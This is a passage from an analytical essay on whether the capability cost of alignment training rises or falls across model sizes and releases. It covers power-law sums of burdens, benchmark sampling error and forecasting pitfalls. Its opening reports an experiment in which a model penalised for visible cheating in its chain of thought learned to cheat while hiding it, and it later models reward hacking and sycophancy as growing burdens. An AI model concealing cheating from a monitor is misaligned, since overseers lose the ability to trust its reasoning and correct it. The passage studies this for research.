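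Rewarding obedience also requires a reliable way to check it. Xu describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it. If newer models find more ways to satisfy a flawed check, their measured obedience could rise while their real obedience barely changes.

Xu's argument predicts that the cost will change abruptly when a developer changes the reward, regardless of the model's size or release date. A gradual decline across generations would need another cause, such as newer models being able to write the same solution in more ways, which would reduce g.

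### Why a sum of power laws steepens

Canale proves a result about the shape of the trend that doesn't depend on what causes the burden. Suppose that the total alignment burden is a sum with one term for each kind of failure:

B(N) = Σ a_r N^(α_r)

where N is again model size and every a_r is positive. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is an average of the exponents α_r, weighted by each term's share of the total, w_r. As N increases, terms with larger exponents make up more of the total and pull the average up. The rate at which the slope rises is

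d(slope) / d(ln N) = Σ w_r (α_r − slope)²

This is the variance of the exponents, which is never negative, so the slope cannot fall.

In an invented example, the burden is 10N^0.3 + N^1.2, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The last column extrapolates from a power law fitted to the two smallest models.

| Parameters | True burden | Local slope | Burden predicted from the two smallest models |
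|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11 | 0.38 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 36 | 0.70 | 36 |
| 100 billion | 291 | 1.08 | 117 |
| 1 trillion | 4,061 | 1.18 | 379 |

Alignment's share of a budget proportional to N starts rising at about 52 billion parameters, although the fitted exponent of 0.51 suggests that the share will shrink as N grows. At a trillion parameters, the fit underestimates the alignment burden by a factor of nearly 11.

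The theorem allows the burden to keep shrinking, though more and more slowly, if every exponent is negative. The decline also slows in Young's law, where τ₀ has an exponent of 0 and m′/d has an exponent of −1 when m′ is fixed. With τ₀ at 0.05 and 100 unrelated capabilities, the tax rate is 0.148 at a width of 1,024 and 0.099 at 2,048. A power law through these two points predicts 0.044 at 8,192, which is below the irreducible τ₀, while Young's law gives 0.062.

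The theorem assumes that the exponents stay constant and that the burdens of different failures add up. Canale notes that if a kind of failure levels off or disappears in large models, small-model fits can overestimate the burden instead. Canale's experiments also cast doubt on the second assumption, because correcting one failure partly corrected another. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky stated dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

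Capability costs can also violate the requirement that every term be positive. Suppose an intervention lowers a score by 8 − 2√N points, where N is the parameter count in billions, because a gain that grows with model size offsets a constant loss. The net loss is 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 4 at 4 billion and zero at 16 billion. A power law fitted to the first two values predicts a loss of 2.7 points at 16 billion, which is too high. The early RLHF results, with losses in small models and gains in large ones, look more like this case. Canale's measured slopes did rise with size, but they describe training effort, which can't be negative.

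If testing misses some failures, and those grow at least as fast as the ones it detects, a fit to the detected failures understates the eventual slope even further.

The theorem also applies only within one release, since a new training method can change both a_r and α_r.

### An observation that would separate the accounts

The most informative measurement would be how much capability models still lose at a fixed level of obedience after training that rewards both correctness and obedience. Researchers could compare models with the same number of parameters but different widths, giving the narrower ones more layers. Before this training, they would measure the signed cosine between the direction for obedience and the direction for each task.

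If incomplete rewards caused the conflict, the capability loss should be close to zero at every model width, except on prompts where obeying makes the task harder. If Young's geometry is right, losses should remain on tasks with negative cosines, and tasks with positive cosines should improve. Greater width should shrink the overlaps that arise by chance but not those that come from the data.

Canale's theorem is compatible with either cause, so testing it requires models with different numbers of parameters. Researchers would use the smaller models to fit a separate exponent for each kind of instruction, then add the fitted curves to predict the total loss in the larger models. If the sum predicts that loss better than a single power law does, the steepening comes from the mixture. If the exponents change with model size, the theorem's assumptions fail and another explanation is needed.

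## When a trade-off on one benchmark can show a trend

Testing any of these theories takes repeated measurements, and most studies report only one. A single trade-off, such as a six-point loss when a model becomes more obedient, shows how much one intervention lowered one model's score. Measuring a second release shows how much the loss differs between the two, but not whether that difference is part of a pattern or peculiar to those models, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. Showing a trend takes at least three comparable measurements, and usually more.

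One benchmark could show a trend in the trade-off if it is run on six releases and the six measurements are comparable. Running twenty benchmarks on a single release would show only how large the trade-off is for that release.

### Conditions for relying on one benchmark

Every release has to receive the same intervention and reach the same level of obedience. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint in the MathIF experiments, they met only the first condition. Qwen3-32B was more obedient before the repetition than the other two models were after it, so the three capability losses were not measured at a common level of obedience.

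Each release's starting score also has to be well away from both 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose an intervention always lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5. A model that starts at 50 per cent loses 12.2 points, one that starts at 90 loses 5.5, and one that starts at 99 loses 0.6. If these were successive releases, the loss in points would almost disappear, although the intervention did the same damage each time when measured in log-odds. A similar problem arises near zero, where a model that answers 3 per cent of the questions correctly can't lose more than three points.

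Contamination, where a model saw the test problems during training, could bias the trend in either direction. A newer model may still recall a memorised answer under an intervention that would have disrupted real reasoning, which makes its loss look smaller. An added constraint may instead make a problem harder to recognise, so the model loses points it had earned only from memory and its loss looks larger.

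A general claim about capability also requires that losses on the benchmark track wider losses, which is a stricter condition than its scores tracking wider ability. Better models may score higher on both mathematics and knowledge tests, yet an intervention can lower one score without lowering the other. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI in a short phase after pretraining, the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by six points and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose by one. A researcher could check whether a benchmark meets the condition by measuring losses on many benchmarks in a few earlier releases and seeing whether the loss on the chosen one predicted the average loss.

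Such a check can go out of date. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that a model's pretraining loss corresponds closely to its capabilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. New model generations usually use different data, so a relationship that held across sizes of Qwen2.5 would need checking again in Qwen3.

A single benchmark can show a trend if the claim is only about the task it tests. For example, a company that uses models only to solve word problems without using commas can track how much accuracy each generation loses by avoiding commas, and ignore other tasks.

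### Sampling error on 420 problems

Even under ideal conditions, a benchmark contains only a sample of the problems it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to allow for this. If s₀ and s₁ are the scores before and after the intervention and n is the number of problems, then treating the two runs as independent gives:

95% margin = 1.96 × √( s₀(1 − s₀)/n + s₁(1 − s₁)/n )

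For Qwen3-32B on MathIF, s₀ is 0.700, s₁ is 0.638 and n is 420, so the margin is about 6.4 points. The same formula applies to obedience.

| Model | Correctness lost | Margin | Obedience gained | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.3 | ±6.0 | 4.5 | ±5.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 21.9 | ±6.5 | 1.0 | ±4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2 | ±6.4 | 15.5 | ±6.7 |

Qwen3-32B's loss is just within its margin, so by this calculation it could be zero. The 1.5B model lost 3.1 points more than Qwen3-32B, but their combined margin is √(6.0² + 6.4²), or about 8.8 points, so we can't tell which of the two lost more. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B lost 12.6 points more than the 1.5B model and 15.7 more than Qwen3-32B, and both differences exceed their margins of about 9 points. Because it is the middle model in size, the results don't support a steady rise or fall in loss with size.

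The exchange rates, meaning points lost per point gained, are even less certain because only Qwen3-32B clearly became more controllable. For the other two models, the gain could be zero, which would leave the rate undefined.

The 1.5B model lost 29 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen3-32B lost 9 per cent. This difference in relative loss is just significant at the 5 per cent level (p ≈ 0.04), but the differences in points and in log-odds are not significant. A researcher could report the result as weak evidence only if they had chosen relative loss beforehand, rather than after trying every measure.

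The margins of error for obedience are probably too narrow. The 420 prompts share at most 60 constraints and combinations of constraints, and a model that can't satisfy one combination will tend to fail on every prompt that uses it. Miller recommends treating such groups as clusters, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the true errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

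### Pairing answers and repeating runs

Treating the runs as independent throws away useful information, because the model attempted the same 420 problems both times. A problem it solved in both runs, or failed in both, tells us nothing about the loss. Only the problems that changed outcome matter:

paired standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

where b is the number of problems that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Qwen3-32B had 26 fewer correct answers, so b − c is 26. Suppose b was 46 and c was 20. The margin would then be 3.7 points, and the 6.2-point loss would be clearly real. Fu and colleagues report totals, from which readers can't recover b and c.

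Without those counts, we can make a rough estimate using a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p). The margin for Qwen3-32B's loss would then be about 4.4 points, again small enough to distinguish the loss from zero. The margin for the difference between its loss and the 1.5B model's would still be about 6.2 points, twice the difference itself.

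Much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers. Fu and colleagues sampled answers at random, and their scores are consistent with one answer per problem. Wang calls this randomness prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging several answers to each problem reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance when a model scores near 50 per cent. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging several answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

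On MATH-500, Wang found that data noise was typically less than half of prediction noise. If data noise were half of prediction noise on MathIF, 36 answers to each problem would reduce the 6.2-point margin to about 2.9. A true difference of 3.1 points would then reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent, the usual standard, would take roughly 770 problems with 36 answers each.

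For this intervention, a tester can improve the comparison with less compute by generating one chain of thought and continuing it twice, once with the constraint repeated and once without. The repetition changes nothing until the chain is finished, so any chance variation in the reasoning affects both answers equally. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make the model give nearly the same answer every time, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the data noise.

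A change in capability loss is much harder to detect than the loss itself. The change is the difference between two losses, so its variance is about twice that of one loss, and the number of problems required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Showing that a six-point loss has fallen to three points therefore takes about eight times as many problems as showing that the six-point loss exists. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 questions. In another, a test with 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

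### The precision of a fitted slope

With more than two releases, a researcher can fit a line to the costs and calculate how uncertain its slope is. Canale gives the formula for burdens measured at m model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R factors of ten:

half-width = t × σ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

The half-width is the distance from the fitted exponent to either end of its 95 per cent interval. σ is the typical distance of the points from the line, in natural logarithms, and t comes from a standard table for m − 2 degrees of freedom. For five sizes spanning a factor of 100, S is 13.3 and t is 3.18, so the half-width is 0.87σ. Seven sizes over the same range would reduce it to 0.63σ.

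Estimating an exponent to within 0.1 from five sizes requires σ to be at most 0.11, so the burden at each size has to lie within about 11 per cent of the line. For a loss of 6.2 points, that is 0.7 points, but the unpaired standard error of that loss on MathIF is 3.2 points.

A capability cost can be negative, so for successive releases it is safer to fit the cost in points than its logarithm. If the horizontal axis is the release number, the half-width of the slope's confidence interval for five releases is about 1.0σ per release. Wang's rule implies a standard error of 2.2 points for a paired loss on MathIF. If σ is 2.2 points, the slope is uncertain by 2.2 points per release in either direction, and a steady fall in the cost from six points to two over the five releases would be indistinguishable from no change.

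For three releases, the half-width is 9σ, or about 20 points per release. Three releases leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so t is 12.7. A researcher could get a much narrower interval by using the known sampling error instead, but this assumes that releases deviate from a straight line only because of sampling error. That is a strong assumption, because much changes between releases.

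These calculations also apply to claims that a trade-off persists. A slope that isn't significantly different from zero may just be imprecisely estimated. To show persistence, a researcher would choose in advance the largest change they would consider negligible, say half a point per release in either direction, and then show that the slope's whole confidence interval falls within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses such equivalence bounds. It also runs a null test, comparing two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't detect a change where there is none.

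### How extrapolations fail

Even a precise slope describes only the releases used to estimate it. No record exists of forecasts of the capability cost, but researchers have often tried to predict benchmark scores from smaller models, with mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

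Small changes in the setup could also reverse the result. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in another, although both trained models on the same text and differed only in details such as the model's design and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range, while the other covered a wider range and found one. Comparing two reasoning models released less than two months apart, such as QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, could miss a trend for the same reason.

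*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that curves fitted directly from training compute to benchmark score extrapolate fairly steadily. They extrapolated better than a two-stage method that first estimates how well the model will predict text and then converts this into a score. The two-stage method often fitted the existing data better, but errors in its first stage grew in the second. A close fit to past releases is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

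Forecasting a capability cost is harder than forecasting a score because it requires forecasting two curves, one with the intervention and one without. If each forecast is typically wrong by two points and the errors are independent, the forecast cost will typically be wrong by 2.8 points. The errors may partly cancel because both curves describe the same models, but they would have to cancel almost completely for the forecast of a three-point cost to be useful.

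Saturation has already distorted one estimate of alignment effort, Canale's exponent for false answers, because the largest Qwen2.5 model started so close to the target. The opposite problem arises when small models score no better than chance on a task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a way to forecast accuracy on such tasks from a continuous measure of text prediction, which keeps improving while accuracy stays at chance. However, tiny errors in that measure produced large errors in the predicted accuracy.

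A trend can also reverse outside the range of the data. A power law fitted to the small models' losses in the early RLHF experiments could not have predicted the large models' gains.

Changes in the training recipe are harder to allow for, because they are often the reason for a new release. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about AI behaviour had effects that survived later training. When OpenAI trained a model on the same kind of documents and then put it through long reasoning training, the harm from documents about misaligned AI mostly disappeared, even in situations close to those the documents described. Someone extrapolating from the earlier experiments would have expected the harm to last.

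Selective reporting can make a trend appear where none exists. Suppose the true cost doesn't change between two releases, and a developer measures it on ten benchmarks, each with a standard error of 3.2 points for the change. On average, the largest apparent fall would be about five points. If the developer published only that result, the cost would appear to have dropped sharply.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every comparison a researcher ran, not only those that look worth publishing. One of its options, Holm's method, compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k. With four ways of expressing a loss, that threshold is 0.0125, so the p-value of 0.04 for relative loss on MathIF would not be significant.

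Disclosed selection can still exaggerate a trend. Liu and colleagues disclosed that they had chosen the best checkpoint for EOPSA but not for the older method. A reader who plotted the two results by date would nevertheless see more progress than if both methods had been treated equally.

### Forecasts of the alignment tax

Optimists expect the alignment tax to fall or become negative, because they think aligned models are better products. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that alignment research is likely to be a source of competitive advantage. Developers adopted RLHF largely because people found the resulting models more useful. If companies keep the interventions that improve their products and drop the ones that don't, the average capability loss from those still in use should fall.

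Results from better methods support this view. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes safety training that avoids changing the model in directions its general abilities use. Most benchmark scores fell by less than one point, and none fell by more than 2.67. Most of the other safety methods tested significantly reduced mathematics and coding scores. Tice and colleagues are also optimistic that minor changes to their method could remove the small losses it causes.

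However, whether a tax is negative depends on the baseline. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 on a benchmark, a version trained only to be helpful scores 70, and a version trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 68. Training for both has a tax of −8 points compared with the pretrained model, but adding harmlessness has a tax of 2 points compared with the helpful-only version. A company would use RLHF for the 8-point gain, but would be tempted to leave out the harmlessness training to avoid the 2-point loss.

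The baseline also changes. Once every developer uses a technique that improves capability, it becomes part of the ordinary model, and the next safety intervention has to be compared with that model. A negative tax on one technique is therefore a one-time gain and doesn't imply that the next technique will have a lower tax. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits is stronger evidence for the optimists because the model trained for those traits scored higher than a baseline given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. But the experiment compared only one pair of training runs, so it doesn't show whether the tax is changing across model generations.

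The best argument that a tax will persist is mathematical. The models that satisfy a constraint are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more capable than the best model overall. With perfect training, the tax could be zero but never negative. Young adds that it might stay above zero because some capabilities overlap, at any model width, with what safety training suppresses.

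This argument has little bearing on the models that companies train, because those models fall well short of the best possible and an intervention can improve them while also constraining them. It also doesn't establish how large the remaining tax is or whether it will be the same in five years. Even Young's irreducible part depends on the training data, which developers change with every generation.

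Some definitions of the safety tax assume that it will persist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines it as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and traces the idea to image classifiers that became less accurate when trained to resist attacks. This history shows that the problem is old, but we still need measurements to determine whether the loss is inevitable.

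*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives another reason to expect a lasting burden. It proves that, under certain geometric conditions, later fine-tuning on harmless tasks must damage a model's alignment, with the damage growing as the fourth power of the training time. Doubling that time would multiply the damage by 16, so a short test could easily miss it. Developers who keep adding new skills would then have to keep repairing alignment, even if each repair used a method that spares general abilities. However, the theorem doesn't show that these repairs would reduce capability.

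Canale argues that the direction depends on the risk and the method. Canale's review of earlier work includes an example from Qwen2.5 models that process images as well as text. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, the rate at which models relied on the wording of a question instead of the image fell from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent, while the rate at which they deferred to a user's false description of an image rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent. An average of the two rates would hide both changes. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise concludes that existing studies don't justify assuming a loss is unavoidable.

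This view fits the evidence best, but it may be useless for planning. A developer who asks whether next year's model will lose more capability learns only that some losses may grow and others may shrink. A forecast would require a separate trend estimate for each risk and method, and most of those estimates don't exist.

Canale uses a toy model to show which failures would matter most in the long run. Correcting failures uses part of a capability budget that grows with model size. The effort needed also grows with model size, with an exponent of 0.6 for jailbreaks, 1.0 for sycophancy and 1.15 for reward hacking. The model doubles in size each cycle, and the unused share of the budget rises at first, from 53 to 61 per cent. Reward hacking then comes to make up most of the correction effort, and by the 22nd cycle the total effort exceeds the budget. A power law fitted to the early sizes gives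 an exponent of 0.91, which would wrongly suggest that the budget would remain sufficient.

Canale chose these numbers for illustration, and the burdens of real corrections may not simply add up. But if they do, the fastest-growing burden eventually decides the outcome, even if it is among the smallest today. A researcher with money to track only a few burdens would learn more about the long run from those that seem to be rising than from the largest ones.
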